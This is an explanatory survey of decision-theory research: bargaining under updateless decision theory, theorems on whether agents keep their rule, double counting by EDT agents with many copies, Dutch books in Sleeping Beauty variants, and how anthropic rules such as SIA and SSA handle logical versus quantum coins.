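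### A bargain between branches

Demski also suggests treating an updateless policy as a bargain between branches. He illustrates this with an agent that has $500 and faces five requests from Omega, all based on the same coin. Nash bargaining, a standard method for dividing gains, chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without an agreement. Demski sets both fallbacks at $0, so the chosen policy maximizes the product of the two branches' final wealth.

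| Payments | Wealth in the branch that benefits | Wealth in the branch that pays | Average wealth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

UDT maximizes the average and pays all five times. The bargain stops at two payments, because each further $100 matters more as a branch runs out of money. An agent with $5,000 facing fifty requests would pay 25 times, so the rule is roughly to give up half of one's wealth.

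The result depends heavily on what happens if the branches can't agree. The natural fallback is that the agent pays nothing and each branch keeps its $500. The branch that pays can then only lose from a deal, so it would refuse to make any payments. Demski acknowledges this problem for a single mugging, and imagines the payments as part of some larger agreement. He hopes that such an agreement would also limit how much Lizard World could demand, but nobody has worked out the details.

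### Will the agent keep its own rule?

The usual defence of UDT is that an agent following it never has a reason to replace it. When Demski defended open-minded UDT in August 2024, he knew of no theorem showing this. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published sketches of three such theorems, for two versions of UDT.

UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that payoffs depend only on what the agent outwardly does and not on whether it rewrote itself. Under that assumption, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and behaves the same way afterwards. They find this unsatisfying because one calculation fixes everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision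 that it can't yet predict.

UDT 1.0 uses the prior to choose one action at a time, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives credence 0.8 to having pressed red the first time, then red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it presses red. A theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out this kind of failure by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues call this a bold assumption that they can't justify, since it is close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

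Their most informative theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one action and can't set off further modifications.
- Modifying itself to take an action is worth as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then taking that action anyway.
- The agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, though not what they will be.
- Its best choice in one situation stays the same when it takes into account that it will choose well in another.
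- It doesn't underestimate how good its best later choice will be.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. An agent with limited computing power usually doesn't know this.

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay had already raised an objection that conflicts with the second assumption. The decision to program an action may have different correlations from the later decision to take it. Suppose a person is programming an AI that will run on a computer the size of Jupiter and make a choice a thousand years later. The person's decision probably correlates with those of other people, while the AI's correlates with those of other very powerful AIs. The AI might cooperate because its choice is evidence that similar AIs will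 cooperate too, but the person may not have that reason to program it to cooperate. An early UDT agent could therefore want to bind its later self to act differently. Demski agrees that ruling this out takes a large assumption, but still considers a theorem based on that assumption a useful check. The objection seems strong for an agent that changes greatly over time, which is when it matters most whether the agent keeps its rule.

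None of the theorems covers logical uncertainty. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they would want with a mugging that uses a biased coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then asks for $10 if the final toss lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega may pay the agent $100, depending on its prediction of what the agent would do on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always pay. The agent should therefore take a fact into account exactly when Omega's prediction depends on it.

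This is a better way to decide which facts to ignore than a fixed delay, but nobody has extended it to calculations. A toss is a separate observation with a known set of alternatives, whereas thinking changes an agent's beliefs in many small ways. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's whole state of belief as the observation, but a logical inductor has no credences about anything as large as a full description of its own beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that does, though it is only a conjecture that it would support a good version of UDT.

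### Acting on present knowledge

Wyeth's 2025 essay, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, questions whether agents should aim for this much consistency with their past selves. If an agent must honour the commitments it would once have made, it is unclear how far back it should look. If it looked back to before it existed, it would have to choose with no knowledge of the actual universe.

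Wyeth instead proposes an agent that starts with EDT and uses everything it currently knows to choose commitments for the future. It would ignore later facts only where it had already seen a reason to. It would pay in counterlogical mugging if it had anticipated the problem before calculating the digit, but not if it first heard of the problem afterwards. Wyeth acknowledges that if such an agent can rewrite itself from the moment it starts running, it will make its first commitments when it knows almost nothing. It might also go through a series of rewrites that nobody can understand. The proposal works best for an agent that learns a good deal of mathematics before it can modify itself, which someone would have to arrange.

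### Wei Dai's open problems

In 2023, Wei Dai listed seven problems that work on UDT had raised, and was no longer sure that the theory was on the right track. None of these problems has a generally accepted solution.

- People care about themselves in particular, and may disagree with their own copies about who should benefit. UDT assumes that agents don't have such preferences.
- Commitment races extend to the order in which agents work things out, and logical updatelessness has no satisfactory form. The 2025 theorems leave this open.
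- UDT turns disagreements about what copied observers should believe into differences in what they care about, but it is unclear where those preferences come from.
- A few CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
- Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.
- Logical counterfactuals have no agreed definition.

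CDT agents can do better than UDT agents in a mixed population. Suppose 90% of a population follows UDT and 10% follows CDT. Random pairs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once, without knowing which theory the other player follows. The UDT agents do best by cooperating, which earns them 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average. The CDT agents defect and earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they have no reason to switch. One reply is that any small group that coordinates separately could gain this way. Wei Dai answers that a UDT minority among CDT agents gains nothing, because the majority defects. The example weakens the claim that every agent would want to adopt UDT, though it doesn't show that CDT is the better theory.

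Kosoy disputes that the problems are wide open, and thinks they reduce to two questions within the theory of incomplete models, one of which is how agents bargain. In Kosoy's account, each agent starts by aiming for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group can guarantee what its members want. While working through Wei Dai's example, Kosoy found that some of the initial claims were wrong and that three or more agents could still end up with an outcome worse for everyone than another available one. The result also depends on how quickly each agent lowers its demands. In Chicken, the slower driver to do so is more likely to drive on.

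## What goes wrong when many copies of an agent bet on mathematics?

Suppose many copies of an EDT agent, spread across a very large universe, face the same bet, and each cares about what all of them win. Because each agent's choice is evidence about the others' choices, it will multiply its stakes by the number of copies it expects to choose as it does. Paul Christiano found that this goes badly wrong if the agent has first updated its credences in the ordinary way.

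Christiano considers an agent that can't check a statement X in its head, such as "some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159." The agent gives X credence 1/2. It has a calculator that displays the right answer 99% of the time and the wrong answer, at random, the other 1%. The calculator displays "true" for X, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

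A lone agent would refuse the bet. Its credence in X is now 0.99, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

Now suppose there are N copies, each with its own calculator. X is either true for all of them or false for all of them, but the calculators go wrong independently. About 0.99N copies see "true" if X is true, and about 0.01N see it if X is false. The agent expects every copy that sees "true" to choose as it does, so by its updated credences accepting is worth

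0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N,

and EDT accepts. Judged ex ante, before any calculator has shown an answer, the same policy is worth

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.5N.

The agent has counted its evidence twice. A calculator is 99 times as likely to show "true" if X is true as if X is false. The agent uses this factor once when it raises its credence in X to 0.99, and again when it notes that 99 times as many copies will bet if X is true. Since 99 × 99 = 9,801, it will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as though its credence were 99.99%, when it should risk no more than $99.

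Christiano's remedy is to skip the initial update. If the agent keeps its credence at 1/2 and only counts copies, it will risk at most $99 to win $1, because 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 equals 0.5 × 0.01N × $99. On this view, EDT's calculation already includes the update, so an agent that also updates beforehand updates twice.

Repeating the bet wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. One commenter imagines training the copies by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on their total earnings. In each round, a random choice determines whether the copies that saw "true" or those that saw "false" may bet on the answer they saw. A copy that gets to bet is in the large, correct group 99% of the time, and its reward is then the total gain of $0.99N. The other 1% of the time, its reward is the total loss of $10N. Its average reward for betting is therefore $0.88N, so it learns to bet. But the small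 group gets to bet in half of the rounds, so the copies lose about $4.5N per round on average. They keep betting because the small group contains few copies to learn from its losses.

### Counting the copies once

An agent with copies can think of itself as one of them, unsure which, and give more credence to cases that contain more copies in its position. Or it can think of itself as choosing for all of them and multiply the stakes by the number of copies. Each method already accounts for the number of copies, so an agent that uses both counts them twice. One critic compares this to combining two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red first and one that adds it last, and putting in the red twice.

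The Sleeping Beauty problem shows the same pattern. On waking, a halfer gives heads a credence of 1/2, and a thirder gives it 1/3. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a set of bets that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it landed heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers every ticket fair. If she buys them all, she loses $5 on heads. She also loses $5 on tails, because she wakes twice and buys the second ticket each time.

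A halfer who follows EDT avoids this loss. On waking, she reasons that if the coin landed tails, she buys the losing ticket on both days. Buying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5, so she refuses. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) similarly defends the halfer by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem.

EDT instead leads a thirder to accept bets that guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) gives a set of such bets due to the philosopher Rachael Briggs. In one version, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, so it has an expected value of $1.50. The bet at each waking loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. When she wakes, the thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3 and, following EDT, counts the $6 twice, so she values the bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67. She accepts all the bets and ends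 up $2 poorer however the coin lands.

Briggs proved in 2010 that the other two pairings, thirders with CDT and halfers with EDT, are safe from Dutch books in problems of this kind. Agents of both kinds accept a bet exactly when the sum of P(W) × n(W) × x(W) over all worlds W is positive. Here P(W) is the credence in W before the experiment, n(W) is the number of wakings in W, and x(W) is what one bet pays there. Thirders who follow CDT weight their credences by n(W), while halfers who follow EDT multiply the stakes by it.

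Combining CDT with SIA, the assumption behind the thirder's answer, has good support. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest possible ex ante payoff if her choices affect neither her later wakings nor her other bets. For cases where choices do interact, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites a more general result by Piccione and Rubinstein. If an agent's choice is linked only to those of exact copies, and it uses CDT with SIA and expects to follow the best ex ante policy, it has no reason to depart from that policy.

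The pairing even works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the agent. An agent that gives credence 1/2 to being the simulation expects that, if it is, taking one box will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more to the agent than taking both. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to imperfect copies, as long as the copies' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy.

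But an agent may also have no reason to depart from a bad policy. In one of their examples, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who imitates her imperfectly and has to choose twice. CDT with SIA permits her never to cooperate, to cooperate about 36% of the time, or to cooperate about 88% of the time. The 88% policy has the highest expected payoff of all and the 36% policy has the lowest.

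The suitable rule for EDT is SSA with the narrowest reference class, which contains only observers with exactly the agent's evidence. An agent using this rule excludes worlds where nobody has that evidence and otherwise keeps its prior. In Christiano's case, some calculators show "true" even if X is false, so the agent excludes nothing. Its credence in X stays at 1/2, and an agent using EDT then finds the right odds by counting copies.

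### A bet on two statements

An agent following EDT can run into trouble even when it updates on a proof rather than on the output of an unreliable calculator. A commenter on Christiano's case, who had thought that updating on a proof was safe, found a counterexample and simplified it in April 2026.

Let Y1 and Y2 be unrelated mathematical statements, each with credence 1/2, and let X now be the statement that both are true, with credence 1/4. Half of the N copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. A copy succeeds if its statement is true, and no copy has time to try both. After our agent proves Y1, its credence in X rises to 1/2, as conditionalization requires, and someone offers it a bet on X.

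The agent reasons that if X is true, the copies working on Y2 have proved it too, so N copies will bet and win. If X is false, then Y2 is false, and only the N/2 copies that proved Y1 will bet and lose. Because twice as many copies bet when X is true, the agent is willing to risk $2 to win $1. It calculates that it would break even at those stakes, since 0.5 × N × $1 equals 0.5 × N/2 × $2.

Before anyone proves anything, there are four equally likely cases. Their total payoffs show that the copies should risk no more than $1.

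| Case | Copies that bet | Total if each risks $2 to win $1 | Total if each risks $1 to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | N | $N | $N |
| Only Y1 true | N/2 | −$N | −$0.5N |
| Only Y2 true | N/2 | −$N | −$0.5N |
| Neither true | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | −$0.25N | $0 |

The agent goes wrong because its proof of Y1 excludes the third case, the only one in which copies that proved Y2 bet and lose. The agent therefore ignores those copies' losses but still counts their winnings when both statements are true.

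In May 2026 the commenter added a Dutch book. A bookmaker offers each copy one bet before the copy tries to prove its statement and another if it succeeds.

| Case | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements true | −$1.00 | $0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Only the copy's own statement true | $1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |
| The copy's own statement false | $0 | Not offered | $0 |

The first bet is worth 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.25 × $1.00 = 2.5 cents to each copy. After a proof, a copy following EDT values the second bet at 0.5 × N × $0.70 − 0.5 × N/2 × $1.20 = $0.05N, so it accepts that too. This isn't quite a sure loss, because a copy that fails to prove its statement breaks even. But the bookmaker could charge a cent for the first bet, and the bet would still look profitable. Every copy would then lose money in every case.

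### Two Beauties with one bank account

Conitzer found almost the same Dutch book more than ten years earlier. The main version involves one Beauty with erased memories, but a second needs no memory loss. White and Black are psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate during the experiment. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and with probability 1/2 both do. Beforehand, they can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if only one of them wakes. Each twin who wakes can then pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if both wake.

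If White and Black buy every ticket, they lose $2 whatever happens. If one wakes, they pay $44 and collect $42, and if both wake, they pay $68 and collect $66. The first ticket costs $20 and is worth $21 to them, so they buy it. When White wakes, her credence that Black is awake too is 2/3. Under CDT, she values the second ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and refuses it because it costs $24. Under EDT, she expects Black to choose as she does, so if she buys, the pair gains $18 if both are awake and loses $24 if she is alone. Her expected gain is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts.

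White waking is like the agent proving Y1, except that the probabilities differ. Each learns that one of two things has happened and bets that both have.

| | Two Beauties | Two statements |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of both | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Prior probability of exactly one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Prior probability of neither | 0 | 1/4 |
| Credence in both, after learning of one | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Most one should risk to win $1 | $2 | $1 |
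| Most an agent following EDT will risk | $4 | $2 |
| Risk per $1 in the bookmaker's second bet | $2.67 | $1.71 |

In both cases the bookmaker picks a price between what the agents should accept and what they will accept. Neither bookmaker needs to know more than the agents do. In the case of the twins, for example, two bookmakers sharing an account could each accompany one twin, sleeping and waking when she does.

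Halfers who follow EDT can be Dutch-booked here. Briggs proved that they can't be if Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes, but White and Black have different information. Their positions are still so alike that each takes her own choice as evidence about the other's. SIA and SSA with the narrowest reference class both give White a credence of 2/3, so switching between them doesn't help.

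### Which copies count

Another commenter replied that it doesn't matter that the two-statement bet is about logic. If Y1 and Y2 were instead independent claims about two physical constants, such as the universe's rate of expansion and its density of ordinary matter, and each copy did a conclusive experiment instead of finding a proof, all the numbers would stay the same. On this view, what matters is which copies the agent thinks its choice is correlated with.

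If the agent thinks that only copies with a proof of Y1 will choose as it does, N/2 correlated copies bet regardless of whether X is true. Their number then cancels out, and the agent risks at most $1 to win $1, as it should. In the calculator bet, the agent instead has to include the copies that saw "false" and suppose that they bet on the answer they saw. N copies then bet in either case, and the agent again risks at most $99. Updating does no harm in these examples when the number of correlated copies is the same in every case that the agent hasn't ruled out.

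This is right about logic, but it doesn't let the agent avoid the Dutch book, because the agent can't choose its correlations to suit its bets. Conitzer considers an agent that never treats a choice made on one piece of information as evidence about choices made on another. But someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left should expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless there is reason to think the side matters. White could be told that different parts of her brain make decisions in the two rooms, but she could also be told that the room has no effect on how she decides, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one such case.

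Even weak correlations cause trouble. Suppose accepting the bet makes the agent only 10 percentage points more confident that the copies with a proof of Y2 will accept. It will then risk up to $1.10 to win $1, which is still more than it should, and a bookmaker can adjust the stakes accordingly.

Some formal theories settle the matter by definition. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines EDT so that the agent considers changing what it does on its present information and holds the rest of its policy fixed. Under that definition, White would refuse the second ticket, because its expected value is 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2. Armstrong (2011) instead makes the agent's beliefs about how decisions are linked an explicit part of anthropic decision theory. Armstrong's approach seems better, since whether two agents' decisions are linked depends on how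 they reason, not on how EDT is defined.

The table compares the pairings, assuming that all copies with parallel evidence make the same choice. Each figure is the most an agent would risk to win $1. The Sleeping Beauty bet is a bet on tails at each waking, and "narrow SSA" means SSA with the narrowest reference class.

| Decision rule and credences | Sleeping Beauty | Calculator | Two statements |
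|---|---|---|---|
| Best ex ante | $2 | $99 | $1 |
| CDT with SIA | $2 | $99 | $1 |
| CDT with narrow SSA | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| EDT with SIA | $4 | $9,801 | $2 |
| EDT with narrow SSA | $2 | $99 | $2 |
| EDT without updating | $2 | $99 | $1 |

If SSA's reference class includes all N copies, SSA gives the same results as SIA in the calculator and two-statement bets, because the number of copies doesn't depend on X.

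CDT with SIA does as well here as EDT without updating, but an agent using it won't cooperate with a copy in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if the agent can tell which player it is. Theories other than EDT can also double count. As another reader of Christiano's case pointed out, a theory that uses logical counterfactuals to work out the agent's effect on all its copies would make the same mistake if the agent updated first.

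### Buy and copy

The "buy and copy" case gives a less appealing result for EDT with SIA. An agent has $10 and cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It can donate the $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself, with whatever memories and evidence it likes.

The agent considers buying the ticket and, if the ticket wins, making 1,000 copies that have exactly the evidence it has now. Under SIA, it weights each outcome's probability by the number of observers with that evidence. Winning gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Conditional on following the plan, its credence in winning is therefore 10.01/11, or 91%, and it expects the charity to receive $91. Donating directly gives the charity $10, so it buys the ticket. Ex ante, the chance of winning is only 1%,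 so the plan gives the charity $1 on average.

Jesse Clifton agrees that this behaviour is bad but blames EDT itself, not the combination of EDT with updating. The agent chooses the plan because following it would be good news about the lottery, although making copies after a win doesn't make a win more likely. The investor who pays because of a message about a scandal makes a similar mistake. Clifton understands that a theory based on counterfactuals, such as functional decision theory, wouldn't buy the ticket, and suggests considering such a theory that still updates.

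That would deal with the lottery case but not the calculator case, since an agent using such a theory would still count its copies after updating. Clifton doesn't find the calculator result obviously wrong, and thinks SIA's tendency to favour worlds with more copies should be judged separately from how SIA works with a decision theory.

### Does the loss show a mistake?

DiGiovanni defends EDT combined with updating, whether by SIA or by SSA with a broad reference class. In Briggs's example, if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, when she has learned nothing yet, EDT tells her to commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't commit, she thinks tails more likely when she wakes, and the second bet looks good whether or not she took the first. The two bets together are a sure loss from Sunday's point of view, but she is no longer deciding from that point of view. DiGiovanni compares this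 to refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging when one had no chance to commit.

DiGiovanni's other main argument is that an agent's beliefs shouldn't depend on its values or its decision theory. The double count affects only agents that follow EDT and care about what their copies win. A selfish agent could update on the calculator and still refuse the bet. If the double count were a reason not to update, an agent's opinion about X would have to depend on how much it cared about its copies' winnings, and an agent undecided between CDT and EDT would have to update partway. DiGiovanni also notes that Conitzer's bets exploit EDT even with the narrowest reference class, so wanting to avoid Dutch books doesn't single out that rule.

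The argument about beliefs is persuasive, but it doesn't justify taking the bet. An agent can be 99% sure of X, say so when asked, and still evaluate policies by its prior when its copies' money is at stake. DiGiovanni grants that if an agent chooses policies this way, it makes no difference which anthropic rule shapes its beliefs. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent should care how its choice looked before it learned anything.

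DiGiovanni supports the view that it needn't by citing the philosopher Brian Hedden, who treats the stages of one person's life as different people. Different people can each act rationally and still predictably end up worse off together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer considers this comparison for White and Black and points out that the two Beauties, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, want exactly the same thing. The copies in Christiano's case also share a goal, which makes it harder to excuse a policy that they would all have rejected beforehand.

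A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay adds that any agent expecting such bets has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops updating. The commenter argues that most later agents would then descend from agents that had rewritten themselves, and that it would be strange if almost no agent formed beliefs the correct way. DiGiovanni replies that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, and that an agent not bound in this way is in a different position.

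### May the agent still learn mathematics?

Finnveden took Conitzer's result to show that EDT shouldn't be combined with any updating on observations, but wasn't sure about updating on logical facts. Another reader of Christiano's case asked whether someone who accepts this conclusion can still learn mathematics and think of new hypotheses, or has to freeze those credences too.

The two-statement bet suggests that the case against updating applies to proofs too. Its inventor thinks the case is weaker for proofs, however, partly because it is rarer for an agent to have proved just one part of a compound statement than to have an unreliable calculator. The inventor also sees no logical counterpart to "buy and copy".

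An agent that doesn't update on a proof can still act on it. It can adopt the policy of betting on X only if it finds a proof of Y1 or Y2, and evaluate that policy by its original credences. This is easy when the agent is given the four cases and the number of copies that succeed in each. Otherwise it has to use mathematics to work out how many copies would find which proofs. It then has to decide which theorems to use in evaluating policies, which is the problem of logical updatelessness again.

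Clifton suggests that an agent should act on its best estimate of what an ideal agent would calculate. If the ideal agent evaluates policies by a fixed prior, a limited agent should estimate the results, including how good each policy for handling new proofs would be. It could then keep learning mathematics, because each theorem might improve its estimates. Clifton admits that it is very unclear how to form these estimates.

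A further difficulty arises if the ideal agent already knows every theorem. It would calculate that the policy of betting after any proof produces a gain for N copies if both statements are true, and a loss for N/2 copies if only one is. A limited agent that has proved Y1 gives each of these valuations a credence of 1/2, so it again estimates that it should risk up to $2 to win $1.

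## Why do anthropic answers depend on how the problem is stated?

An anthropic question is about what an observer should conclude from the fact that it exists, or that it is one observer rather than another. Sleeping Beauty faces one when she wakes. Copies of an observer can disagree about such questions before they place any bets, and a small change in wording can change the answer by a factor of billions.

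*Ramblings on the Self Indication Assumption* poses a problem about the digit of pi at position 10^100. If the digit is even, someone creates 10^10 people with blue eyes and one with brown eyes. If it is odd, they create one person with blue eyes and one with brown eyes. Everyone knows the plan, but nobody can calculate the digit. One of these people looks in a mirror, sees blue eyes, and wonders how likely the digit is to be even.

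### Blue eyes and brown eyes

Under SIA, this person compares the numbers of possible people with blue eyes. There are 10^10 if the digit is even and one if it is odd, so the odds are 10^10 to 1 that it is even. Under SSA, with everyone created in the reference class, the probability that a random member of the class has blue eyes is almost 1 if the digit is even and 1/2 if it is odd, so the odds are only about 2 to 1 that it is even.

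Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives formulas that cover both rules. Suppose hypotheses A and B start out equally likely. Let D_A be the number of people who have your evidence if A is true, and C_A the size of the reference class if A is true. The odds of A against B are then

D_A/C_A : D_B/C_B under SSA, and D_A : D_B under SIA.

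Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the size of the reference class cancels, so the answer is the same for any class that includes everyone who might have your evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the answer depends on which class you choose. If the class contains only people with blue eyes, the odds fall to 1 to 1.

A person with brown eyes gets very different answers from SIA and SSA. There is exactly one such person whatever the digit is, so SIA gives odds of 1 to 1. Under SSA, a random person has brown eyes with probability 1/2 if the digit is odd and about 1 in 10^10 if it is even, so the odds are about 5 billion to 1 that it is odd. Someone following SSA could therefore look in a mirror and become almost certain of the parity of a digit that no computer can reach. Someone with blue eyes could become similarly certain by following SIA.

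The digit can be replaced with a quantum measurement that is equally likely to find a particle's spin up or down, with up leading to the large population and down to the small one. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both results happen in separate branches of the universe, so both populations exist and the question becomes which branch a person is in. The up branch contains 10^10 times as many people with blue eyes as the down branch, and each branch contains one person with brown eyes. If every person counts equally, SSA now agrees with SIA, because all the possible people exist.

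| Version and rule | Odds on even or up, blue eyes | Odds on even or up, brown eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, SIA | 10^10 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Digit, SSA with everyone in the class | 2 : 1 | 1 : 5 billion |
| Digit, SSA with one eye colour in the class | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Measurement, all three rules | 10^10 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

The last row assumes many-worlds and counts everyone equally across branches. Picking a branch at random and then a person within it gives the same answers as SSA gives for the digit. SSA also gives those answers for the measurement if only one result happens, so someone using SSA would have to decide how to interpret quantum mechanics before saying how likely the spin was to be up.

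The example of the person with brown eyes is motivated by the question of whether atoms are conscious. If atoms were as conscious as brains, conscious atoms would vastly outnumber brains, and an observer with a brain would be like the one person with brown eyes among 10^10 with blue. Under SSA, finding that one is a brain is overwhelming evidence against conscious atoms. Under SIA it is no evidence at all, so someone who starts with an open mind about conscious atoms has to keep an open mind.

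### Does the kind of coin matter?

*Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024) lists four positions on Sleeping Beauty. Thirders raise their credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2 if Beauty learns that it is Monday. Standard halfers raise theirs from 1/2 to 2/3, since learning the day rules out one of the two tails wakings. Double halfers stay at 1/2. A fourth group thinks the problem is ambiguous or has some other answer.

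In 2014 Garrabrant described a view on which the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem depends on the kind of coin used. Suppose a photon's path through a half-silvered mirror decides how often Beauty wakes. On many-worlds, both paths occur. Beauty wakes once in the heads branch and twice in the tails branch, so one in three wakings is in the heads branch and her credence in heads should be 1/3. Now suppose the parity of a remote digit of pi decides instead. Only one of the two schedules is logically consistent, so Beauty can't compare the number of wakings in the two worlds. She was going to wake whatever the digit was, so waking gives her no reason to move from 1/2.

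Garrabrant offered this as one of several possible reasons to treat the two kinds of coin differently, but didn't endorse them all. One that Garrabrant did endorse involves a device that destroys the Earth if a coin lands heads. Most people would probably prefer the device to use a quantum coin, because the Earth would then survive in half of the branches, whereas a device that used a digit of pi might destroy it in all of them. A commenter replied that this preference shows only that people don't value surviving worlds in proportion to their number.

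Another commenter thought the Sleeping Beauty argument works only because every run uses the same digit. If each run uses a different remote digit, about half of the digits will be even. Over many runs, a third of all wakings will occur in heads runs, as they would with photons.

*Anthropic probabilities a different approach* proposes the rule that we should count observers when experiments of the same kind come out both ways, and keep the prior when there is only one outcome and nobody knows which. A reader summed this up as "SSA for logical coins and SIA for quantum coins" and raised a difficulty. Suppose an experimenter makes a quantum measurement, puts the result through a function that is extremely hard to reverse, and tells Beauty the output before she sleeps. Her uncertainty is now logical, because with enough computing power she could work out the result from what she already knows.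 It would be strange if this changed her credence from 1/3 to 1/2.

The author argues that Beauty's credence should be 1/3 whether a coin toss or a single mathematical fact sets the number of wakings. Her credence depends on how often the outcome varies among situations she can't tell apart from her own. Many people in many worlds are in such situations, some after heads and some after tails. Similarly, she can't distinguish the mathematical fact from others of the same kind that turn out differently. The theory therefore agrees with SIA about ordinary versions of Sleeping Beauty. It departs from SIA only for one-off facts, such as how many observers the universe contains, and even then only on a further assumption about consciousness.

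The reader's next example shows how much the answer depends on what else exists. God creates a billion green people if a logical coin lands heads and a trillion if it lands tails. If this is the only coin, a green person should give heads a credence of 1/2. If God also uses a second logical coin to choose between a billion and a trillion purple people, the green person's credence in heads for the green coin falls to just over 1/4. With many colours, each with its own coin, it falls to about 1 in 1,000. The green coin is the same in every case, but when there are other colours, being green is evidence that there are many green people.

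Neal treats logical and physical coins alike. He lets readers replace a coin in his examples with the parity of the 1,341,735th digit of pi, provided the people involved don't know it. He rejects both SSA and SIA as ad hoc, and proposes that people condition on the fact that someone with exactly their memories exists. Suppose any given person with blue eyes has a 10^−30 chance of having your exact memories. The chance that someone has them is then about 10^−20 if the digit is even and 10^−30 if it is odd, so the odds are again 10^10 to 1 that the digit is even.

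Neal's method avoids choosing a reference class, but its answer depends on how alike the people are. If all the people with blue eyes were exact duplicates, someone with your memories would exist whether the digit was even or odd, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1. Neal restricts the method to universes in which nobody else is likely to have your memories, so it doesn't cover perfect copies of a computer program.

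### Eighteen green rooms

A dilemma from Yudkowsky avoids the dispute over counting by creating the same number of copies in each case. The logical coin is the 256th binary digit of pi, which the agent hasn't looked up. If the digit is 1, 18 copies of the agent wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and if it is 0, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. A copy that wakes in a green room has a credence of 0.9 that the digit is 1, both under SIA and under SSA with all the copies in the reference class.

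Yudkowsky then asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does so only if they all agree. The copies care equally about one another. If the digit is 1, the exchange is worth 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 to them in total. If it is 0, it is worth 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. Before anyone wakes, the policy of agreeing is worth

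0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20.

A copy that has seen a green room instead calculates

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60.

So the agent wants its copies to refuse, but each copy in a green room wants to agree. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that updates on such evidence would rewrite itself to stop doing so.

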